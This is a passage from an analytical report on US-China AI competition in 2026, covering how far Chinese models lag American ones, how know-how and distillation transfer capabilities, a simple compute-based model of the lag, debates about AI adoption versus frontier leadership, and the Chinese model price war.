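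Camba also calls the mineral weapon imprecise, because a ban raises prices for China's own manufacturers. The licensing system has been more selective, letting shipments to Europe recover while American buyers went short. Licensing also works within weeks, so it is more useful in a negotiation than chip controls, which do most of their damage over years. Camba expects the new refineries to reduce China's advantage substantially if they reach their planned capacity by the early 2030s. Until then, Beijing can use the threat of mineral restrictions to bargain over American chip rules in the years when it most needs foreign chips.

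## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do they stay close?

By most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese AI models are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. That lag is short given how much less computing power Chinese developers have. It stays short because they learn a great deal from American work, and because even a large shortage of computing power sets them back only months when the whole field is improving quickly.

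To estimate a lag, evaluators give many models the same tests, find the older American model that did about as well as a new Chinese one, and compare the release dates. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to late 2025 an American model always held first place, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is a slightly different measure, but the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so it is a reasonable guide to China's lag.

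The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, in results published on 1 May. It used a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model has capability c and a task has difficulty d, then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − c))

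CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or sets of tests. It gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

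Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into an index, but people usually quote a model's rank on it rather than a lag in months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It fell to ninth within two months, which shows how heavily a rank depends on the date.

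### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI's estimate of the gap was six months longer, reflecting V4's weaker results on tests that were wholly or mostly private. On three public mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 scored between 96% and 97%, and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. But on a private CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another computer language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%.

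This pattern has two likely explanations. When both models get almost everything right, a test can't show which is better. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. CAISI's results don't separate these causes. The agency is part of a government competing with China, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

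Kimi K3 got even more contradictory reviews. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) on the ranking site Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind on security tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

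These results are compatible because a model can be excellent at short, common tasks and weak at long, difficult ones. An entrepreneur in Los Angeles says in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) that a Chinese model matches Claude for about 70% of his daily work. A harder test would presumably show the gap in the remaining 30%.

The lag has nevertheless shortened in some difficult fields. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute compared models on 70 narrow cyber-security tests. Two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models.

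When the leading models improve faster, the same difference in ability amounts to a shorter lag in months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by 8 points on its index in early 2026, and that the best models had been gaining about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take seven months. The measured lag was only four months, probably because the leaders were improving faster than their earlier average.

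All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on Anthropic's models, including some that only its own staff could use. There are three such models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic has released. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. The real lag matches the lag between released models only if both sides hold models back for the same length of time. If American companies hold theirs back three months longer, the real lag is three months longer.

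### How know-how reaches Chinese developers

Published research is the easiest channel, since anyone can use it. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers use American open-source models extensively, and that American developers use Chinese ones. They give the example of vLLM, a free program that lets the same chips handle two to four times as many requests, which helps most when a company is short of chips.

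Some of the catch-up is China's own work. Chinese laboratories learn from each other. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, explains that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) and Moonshot AI have published research and model weights that other Chinese teams build on. The leading American companies share less, and have usually kept secret even how much computing power they used for each model. According to Jin and colleagues, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into methods that save computing power after the American chip controls of 2022. The bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones.

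People carry knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that people spread know-how between chip factories in this way, but how much this has helped Chinese AI developers is hard to measure.

A company can also learn from a rival's product without seeing how it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. Every competitor could then see that the approach worked, which saved them time on dead ends. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. But American agencies accuse DeepSeek of also training R1 on the outputs of American models, so copying the approach may be only part of the explanation.

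Theft could transfer much more at once, since a stolen copy of a model's weights would give a rival the whole model. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). One case can't show how common theft is, because the most successful thefts go undetected.

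### The dispute over distillation

Of the ways Chinese models keep up, US officials complain most about distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". The technique is legal, and AI companies around the world use it. The dispute is over using a competitor's model as the teacher, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service.

Distillation appeals to Chinese companies because they pay for an answer once and can use it many times. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one case, university researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help improve one of Alibaba's models. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers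 dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called this distillation the "core" of the firms' development strategy.

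The scale of the extraction doesn't show how much it helped. A few billion tokens would be a tiny part of the trillions used to train leading models, but a good answer to a hard question is far more useful for training than the same amount of ordinary text.

Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. Reuters reported that in talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier denied American accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

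The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a motive for favoring their own account, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one gives the developers more credit.

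Some commentators see Kimi K3's uneven results as evidence for the American view. The Decoder argues that the model's weakness in cyber security fits the accusation that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's models. A model trained on another model's outputs could well do better on common tasks than on long, unusual ones. But the results would also fit if Moonshot AI had concentrated on skills its customers wanted, or had lacked the computing power for more training on difficult tasks.

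Distillation explains why Chinese models stay close better than it explains how they could take the lead. Developers can't collect answers from a model until its owner lets people use it, and copying its answers doesn't reproduce all of its abilities. Distillation also gets harder as owners improve their defences. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not last for that reason. If American companies block most distillation, the lag over the following year will be a good test of whether he is right.

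### A simple model of the lag

Computing power and algorithms can partly substitute for each other. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed for some result, adopting it helps a developer as much as doubling its chips. Suppose a model's capability depends on "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the leader's computing power grows h-fold and its algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold each year, its effective compute grows by a factor of h × a each year.

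Now suppose that a follower uses equally good algorithms but has only 1/k of the leader's computing power. It reaches the leader's present level once its effective compute has grown k-fold. If that takes L years, then (h × a)^L = k, which gives:

L = ln k ÷ ln(h × a)

If h = 2.5 and a = 6, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A sixfold compute gap then gives a lag of ln 6 ÷ ln 15 = 0.66 years, or about 8 months, and a 12-fold gap gives about 11 months. Each doubling of the gap adds only about three months, because effective compute doubles in that time.

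If the follower's algorithms improve more slowly than the leader's, the lag grows over time. Suppose the follower's improve fourfold a year and the leader's sixfold. After two years, the leader's algorithms are (6 ÷ 4)², or 2.25, times as efficient as the follower's. A sixfold compute gap has then become a 13.5-fold gap in effective compute, and the lag has grown from about 8 months to 11.5. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps, including the fivefold gap that results from counting all of China's smuggled and rented chips, and the 17-fold gap, the largest in Rhodium Group's projections for 2030.

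| Compute gap | Lag with equally good algorithms | Lag after two years if the follower's algorithms improve fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.1 months | 10.7 months |
| 6 times | 7.9 months | 11.5 months |
| 12 times | 11.0 months | 14.6 months |
| 17 times | 12.6 months | 16.1 months |

The first result, 7.1 months, is almost the same as Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, but this is partly luck because the inputs are uncertain. With a sixfold gap, the lag would be almost 11 months if algorithms improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, and about 6 months if they improved twelvefold.

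The model also leaves out several things that affect the lag:

- It compares countries rather than companies. American computing power is divided among several developers who keep secrets from each other and repeat each other's experiments, and much of it serves customers instead of training new models. The gap between the leading American and Chinese developers could be larger or smaller than the national one.
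- It assumes that new algorithms reach the follower at once. If each one arrives six months late, the lag is about four months longer, but it doesn't keep growing.
- It treats an algorithm as equally useful to everyone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In an invented example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If the benefit rises steadily in between, a developer with a sixth of the computing power loses a little under a fifth of it.
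- It assumes steady growth. If the leader speeds up, for example because AI does more of the research, the same compute gap will be worth fewer months but the leader will achieve more in each of them.

### What can denying computing power achieve?

Kaplan's data raise doubts about how much export controls can do. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest Claude models may well have used more, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about what this means for limits on computing power.

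A training run of 10^26 operations is within China's reach. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed in practice, about 32,000 of them could finish the run in three months. Chinese firms can use the equivalent of almost 2.9 million H100s, so the run would need about 1% of their computing power. The data centre that DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia would have more than twice the computing power needed, at least on paper. The American rule of November 2026 would make such a run impractical in a rented data centre abroad, since 760 H100s would need more than ten years, but it can't stop one in China.

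Chinese developers would still need Anthropic's algorithms to get the same result from the same number of operations. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than most of its competitors. Finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to test many ideas to find the few that work. McCandlish said that computing power is still an important foundation for AI research.

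A formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests how much a shortage could slow that research. It assumes the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With equal labour and a sixth of the computing power, a follower working alone would progress at 6^(−0.45), or about 45%, of the leader's speed. If the leader's algorithms improve sixfold a year, the follower's would improve only about 2.2-fold, and its lag would grow from 8 months to nearly 17 in two years.

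The Chinese lag has not grown like that, most likely because Chinese developers get much of their algorithmic progress from published research, from each other and from American models. American laboratories also duplicate one another's work, which may have made the research gap smaller than the difference in computing power suggests. Export controls therefore seem to do more damage when other channels of capability transfer are also closed, because Chinese developers then have to replace borrowed ideas with experiments they lack the chips to run.

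Cutting off every smuggled and rented chip would raise the compute gap from about 5 times to 12 times, which would add about four months to the lag in the simple model. Keeping new algorithms from Chinese developers for an extra six months would add about as much. But secrecy would also hurt American companies, because their researchers would learn less from each other, and a company that keeps its best model private to prevent distillation can't sell access to it.

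## Does using AI widely matter more than having the best model?

Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, but companies can take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this slower process has determined which countries became the most powerful. If the same is true of AI, using it well in hospitals, factories and offices matters more than having the best model this year.

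### Two theories of technology and power

According to the older "leading-sector" theory, the first country to dominate a new, fast-growing industry gains the most, because it earns unusually high profits while its rivals lack the technology. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, wrote that great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that accepts this theory will pay for advanced research, train a few outstanding experts and try to keep its secrets from rivals.

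Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Ding explains in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that these technologies keep improving for a long time, find uses in many industries and depend on further inventions in those industries. Electricity, for example, raised productivity much more once factories reorganised around it and manufacturers invented the refrigerator and the washing machine. A country gains most from such a technology if it has many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each trade, along with close links between universities and industry, both of which matter more than having the best scientists.

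### The historical cases

In the late 1700s British ironmakers found a cheap way to make wrought iron. Ding said in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) that iron goods were never a large share of British exports and brought in little monopoly profit. The main benefit came after about 1815, when engineers used the cheap iron to build machinery for many industries. Britain had plenty of people who could do this, some trained at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

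Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain, although Britain, France and Germany were all stronger in science and Germany led in chemicals. American manufacturers used machine tools to make standard, interchangeable parts in more industries than their rivals did. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained many but taught them theory more than practice. In the United States, the Morrill Act paid for universities in every state that taught the mechanical arts.

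The leading-sector theory seems to have failed in the case of Japan in the 1980s. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other important new industries, so under that theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. It did not. Ding argues this was because computers spread more widely through the American economy, helped by the growth of computer science degrees, and produced a productivity boom in the 1990s.

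*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews that test this history, along with Ding's reply. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was far smaller and its governments avoided necessary reforms. Ding answers that Japan's GDP reached 71% of the American level in the early 1990s, while China's is now around 65%. That shows Japan was a serious challenger, but not that slow adoption of computers held it back.

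Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find the Japanese case more convincing. Their harder objection is that Ding doesn't specify in advance which training institutions work, so a historian can look at the winner and conclude that whatever it had was effective. Ding accepts that he hasn't specified them, but replies that their form changes over time while their purpose, to spread engineering knowledge widely, does not. Other explanations are difficult to rule out because there are so few industrial revolutions to study, although the book also compares software skills and computer use across a larger group of countries.

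Drezner agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but doubts that the theory can guide policy. He argues that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that the benefits arrive long after the politicians responsible have left office. The first objection is weak for AI, which already has uses in many industries. The second is more serious, since Ding said in 2022 that AI's effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear, counting from the advances of the 2010s.

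### Is China bad at adoption or built for it?

Ding (2023) told a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China is "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its ability to adopt technology. He accepts that China has deployed some technologies, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, on a huge scale, but considers them exceptions.

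Much of Ding's evidence concerns cloud computing, through which many companies get access to AI. In 2018 American firms' cloud adoption rate averaged over 85%, more than double that of Chinese firms. Ding blames the gap partly on Chinese data rules and internet censorship, which make foreign cloud services hard to reach, and partly on state-owned companies' worries about security. He also estimates that China has less than half as many AI specialists as the United States, and cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that China needs 5 million more. Between 2015 and 2019 the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers co-written by university and company researchers as China.

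Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, and AI use through China's public clouds has grown quickly since. But CSIS still described Chinese cloud adoption as relatively low in 2026, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half of the world cloud infrastructure market.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard argue that China's political system is well suited to spreading AI. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they describe China as treating AI as an input into production. In an interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, Chen said that Beijing's AI+ programme sets targets down to individual production processes in shipbuilding, steel and textiles. Local governments pass these targets on, state investors fund companies that make AI products, and large manufacturers agree to be early customers. The home market is big enough for successful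 suppliers to grow quickly. Chen thinks that having the best models doesn't automatically give a country this system.

Humanoid robots are an example of the system's progress so far. Several Chinese makers have each produced more than 1,000 and won contracts with companies such as BYD and CATL. The contracts show that the system can create customers, but not that the robots are useful. Chen says robot hands are still much less dexterous than human ones, and models trained on text are poor at judging distance or anticipating moving objects. He thinks solving these problems could take five to ten years. He also expects the next two or three years of use in China to reveal much more about what AI+ can achieve.

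Ding and Chen agree that adoption is decisive but disagree about whether central direction helps. Ding suspects that decentralised systems respond better when the demand for skills changes, and warns that a government that sets standards early may lock in technology that soon becomes outdated. Both could be right about different uses of AI. A ministry can easily tell steelmakers to install a system that works much the same way in every mill, but it is less likely to know how thousands of small accounting or design firms should change their work. The two approaches also overlap, since Ding recommended in 2022 that governments give small firms vouchers for advanced technical help, and Chinese cities now offer vouchers for using AI models.

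China may face less political resistance to automation at first. Local officials have little formal responsibility for migrant workers, because public services depend on where people are registered, not where they work. But Chen expects AI to replace office workers more than manual workers, and 13% to 20% of young people in Chinese cities are already unemployed. Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* argues that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a matching increase in social disruption. If so, Beijing might slow adoption.

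### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys differ on which country uses AI more, largely because they count different things. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The figure for China comes from The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), and the newest US figure comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The other surveys in the table come from CSIS.

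| Survey | What it counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% | CSIS |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | CSIS |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using generative AI | 26.3% | 15.4% | CSIS |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | The same | 31.3% | 16.4% | Microsoft; The Star |
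| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | The same | 33.0% | – | 凤凰网 |

SAS and Coleman Parkes asked whether organisations use AI, and a company can answer yes even if only one team does. They found American organisations slightly ahead of Chinese ones in fully implementing it. McKinsey found almost no overall difference between Greater China and North America, but respondents in Greater China were more likely to use AI regularly for work, while those in North America were more likely to use it both at work and in their private lives.

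Microsoft's estimates are the only ones here that track the same measure over time. They rely on data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted for people who use other systems, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). That adjustment is difficult in China, where many people use AI mainly on their phones. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage of parts of China is limited. The true Chinese figure could therefore be well above 16.4%, though it would have to be nearly twice as high to match the American one.

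China has more AI users in total, even by Microsoft's figures. CSIS calculated from the November 2025 estimates that about 150 million working-age Chinese people used AI, compared with 58 million Americans. Assuming the same populations, the early 2026 figures would be about 160 million and 69 million. The total matters to developers, who want customers and data, but the share of people using AI matters more for output per worker, which is closer to what Ding means by adoption.

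Chinese executives and investors claimed at a conference in June 2026 that China had an advantage over the US in everyday AI applications, as Shen (2026) reported in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*. They credited the country's many entrepreneurs and engineers. One of those making the claim works for Alibaba, which owns the newspaper that published the report. The article contains opinions but no usage figures.

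The United States ranks only 21st in the world on Microsoft's measure, far behind Singapore and France, partly because Americans in rural counties use AI much less than those in cities, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. In France, 48% of working-age people have used a chatbot, but few people expect this to put the country ahead of the United States in AI. The measure is a weak test of Ding's theory because it counts a person who asks for one recipe the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

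### From use to productivity

A rough formula shows why the number of users is a poor guide to economic gains:

productivity gain = share of workers using AI × share of their hours it affects × improvement in those hours

Suppose 33% of workers in one country use AI for 10% of their hours and produce 30% more in that time. National output per worker rises by about 1%. If only 16% of workers in another country use AI, but for 30% of their hours and with the same improvement, output per worker rises by 1.4%, a larger gain from about half the share of workers. Surveys like Microsoft's measure only the share of people who use AI, so they miss how much of their work they use it for and how much more they produce.

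Early use was mostly light. Ding cites a Reuters Institute survey from April 2024 in which only 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese people used ChatGPT daily. Many respondents had tried generative AI just once or twice.

Factory robots are a better indicator of productive use. China had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS. But China also has more than four times as many working-age people, so it was only slightly ahead relative to its size, with about 2.1 robots per thousand working-age people against 1.8 in the United States. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements and need little AI. Still, the count shows that Chinese manufacturers are willing to automate and know how to do it, which should help them adopt smarter machines later.

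The clearest measured change is in software. Microsoft reports that programmers uploaded 380 million sets of code changes to its GitHub service in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. Code contributions involving AI agents grew 28-fold in ten months, to 2.3 million in March 2026. These figures are strong evidence of intensive use, but more code does not always mean more useful software. The figures are also global, so they do not show which country gained more.

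An effect on a whole economy is much harder to find. CSIS notes that without spending on information-processing equipment and software, American GDP would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. AI was therefore contributing to growth mainly through the construction of data centres, rather than by making workers more productive. China badly needs a productivity gain, though its main AI+ targets do not measure one. Its growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after.

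### Does AI still need skilled people to spread it?

Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them. Unlike a steam engine, an AI model can teach its users, write the software that connects it to a company's systems and do some of the work of the engineers in Ding's theory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it could drive its own adoption by replacing workers. Ding does not address this question in his reply.

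There is some evidence that better models spread faster, even without years spent training more people. Microsoft reports that South Korean use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Japanese use also rose quickly as models improved in Japanese. Other things changed at the same time, including government policy in Japan, but no country could have trained a new generation of engineers in six months. AI coding tools also let people with no programming training build simple software.

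Basic digital skills seem to explain much of the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries. According to Microsoft, 27.5% of working-age people in richer countries used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in poorer ones. About 70% of people in richer countries and 48% in poorer ones had basic digital skills. If everyone who used AI had these skills, the rates among people with them would be 39% and 32%, a much smaller gap. These figures do not show how much advanced engineering skill a country needs to get real economic benefits from AI.

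AI has not yet made software developers unnecessary. US employment of developers rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft attributes the growth to companies ordering more software as it gets cheaper, but says it is too early to know the full effect.

Better models will remove some obstacles to adoption sooner than others. In 2023 the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone reported that companies were hesitating to adopt large models because the models performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks, cost too much to adapt and were hard to compare. The first two problems shrink as models improve and become cheaper. Checking whether a model works is harder to automate, because someone has to decide what counts as good work and take responsibility for mistakes. Companies also have to change their procedures and replace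 equipment, as factories did when they switched to electricity.

For most of these uses, China's lag in models is a minor handicap. If a hospital needs three years to reorganise its work around AI, getting a good enough model eight months later makes only a modest difference. The lag would matter much more if models could do the reorganising themselves, because the country with the best models could then adopt AI faster as well as build it faster.

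In that case, the main limit on adoption could be computing power rather than the supply of engineers. A country could put as many AI workers into its companies as its chips could run. American firms have about five times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so China would be held back less by its shortage of AI specialists and more by its shortage of chips. It would keep its advantage in robots and factories, because even a very capable model needs machines to do physical work.

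## Is AI like solar panels and electric cars, or different?

AI is several industries, and some resemble solar panels much more than others. Robots are the most similar, while chips and the data centres that depend on them are the least. Chinese model developers are in between because they are fighting the same kind of price war but are short of computing power, whereas solar manufacturers had far too many factories.

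The table lists the conditions that helped China catch up in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, with a rough judgement of whether each now favours Chinese firms in AI. For solar panels around 2010, the answer would have been "yes" in nearly every row.

| Condition | Chips | Data centres | Models | Applications | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design is stable enough to catch up with | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
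| Chinese firms can buy the equipment | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese firms have the larger scale | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Know-how is easy to copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Customers can switch supplier easily | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chinese firms can outlast foreign rivals' losses | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Foreign buyers will depend on China | Untested | Untested | Partly | Partly | Partly |

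A Chinese company can easily copy the building and cooling of an American data centre, but most of the cost is in the chips. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the best lithography machines, and most programmers have built their software around Nvidia's chips. Nobody knows how many foreign customers would choose Huawei's chips, because Huawei cannot yet fill its orders at home.

Scale now puts China at a disadvantage in AI chips and models. Chinese solar firms soon became the largest producers, which gave them the lowest costs. In AI, by contrast, Nvidia makes far more chips than Huawei, and OpenAI and Anthropic have far more revenue to help cover the cost of training a model.

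Today's large language models are based on a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so developers can build on what they already know, as the makers of silicon solar panels could. But a model loses its value much faster than a solar panel. Many customers leave a model for a better one within months, while a ten-year-old panel still produces electricity.

### The price war in Chinese models

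ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days (Lin, 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*). Another round of cuts began in May 2026. DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%, and the phone maker Xiaomi cut the price of one of its models by up to 99%. In June, Tencent lowered one price by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models and Alibaba offered half off its latest Qwen model (Jiang, 2026, *AI for less*). Analysts at Bank of America saw only "limited capability gaps" between Chinese developers, which leaves the developers little to compete on except price.

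Some of the causes are the same as in solar. Lin says that more than 30 provincial governments are backing their own AI companies, and that Anhui province's plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its AI investments. In shipbuilding, this kind of support for new entrants wasted the most money. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three more big firms, from other parts of the technology industry, have begun to develop their own models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

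Lin nevertheless thinks market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as the state has. Chinese AI companies offer millions to hire each other's researchers. This hiring may spread know-how between them, much as buying machines spread it between solar firms.

The price war reached American companies in the summer of 2026, after three Chinese developers released models close to the best American ones: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu attributes both decisions to Chinese competition. *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives another explanation common in the industry, that OpenAI may be using its size to put pressure on rivals that rent their computing power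 and don't yet make money. Both explanations could be true, but under the second, an American company has the advantage that Chinese firms had in solar.

### Are Chinese developers selling below cost?

Solar manufacturers lost billions of dollars because prices fell below their costs. DeepSeek, whose models are among the cheapest, seems to earn a high margin. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou 2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the company sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, its cost is a sixth of the revenue it brings in, which leaves a gross margin of about 83%. The reported margin for the first seven months of 2026 was 82.9%.

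That margin excludes research, salaries and sales, so DeepSeek could still be losing money overall. But the margin shows that a developer can cut prices because its costs have fallen. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, stores data while answering in only a quarter of the scarce high-bandwidth memory its predecessor needed, and the company lowered prices soon after.

Other developers may have much thinner margins. Openzeka, an Nvidia distributor, tested Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Renting such a server costs about $72 an hour, and in that time it processed about 4 million input tokens and produced as many output tokens, so a million of each costs almost $18. Alibaba charges foreign customers $8 for the same quantity from Qwen3.8-Max, a model of similar size, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global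 developers*. Either Alibaba runs its model more than twice as efficiently as Openzeka did in its test, or it is selling at a loss. Greater efficiency is plausible, because Alibaba owns its data centres and can spread requests across many servers.

One common definition of dumping is charging foreign customers less than domestic ones, and Alibaba is not doing that. The same quantity costs 48 yuan, or about $7, in China.

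The clearest difference between AI and solar is that computing power is scarce. Solar manufacturers have so much spare capacity that they can easily supply the customers they win by cutting prices, whereas a model developer needs more chips to serve new customers. Since August DeepSeek has charged twice as much during Beijing's working hours as at other times, which moves some requests to periods when its chips would otherwise be idle. American companies are short of capacity too. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Andy Jassy of Amazon expects demand to exceed supply in both 2026 and 2027.

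China therefore has too many model developers but too few good chips, even though some local data centres are half empty. The chip shortage limits how far a price war can go. Developers can keep cutting prices as long as they get more out of each chip, but deeper cuts would bring more requests than they could handle.

### Will models become commodities?

A commodity is a product, such as copper or a standard solar panel, that buyers choose mainly on price because one seller's is much like another's. In the Vox article *AI could end up too cheap to control*, Levitz (2026) argues that frontier models may be becoming commodities. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each partly because they expect the enormous cost of building a frontier model to keep competitors out. If a cheaper rival can match every advance within months, the leaders still pay that cost, but it no longer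 protects them from competition. AI could then be extremely useful without making its developers very profitable.

Prices in mid-2026 did not look like those of a commodity. The table shows what developers charged for a million tokens of output.

| Model | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | Tunguz |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25.00 | Tunguz |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $10.00 | Liu |
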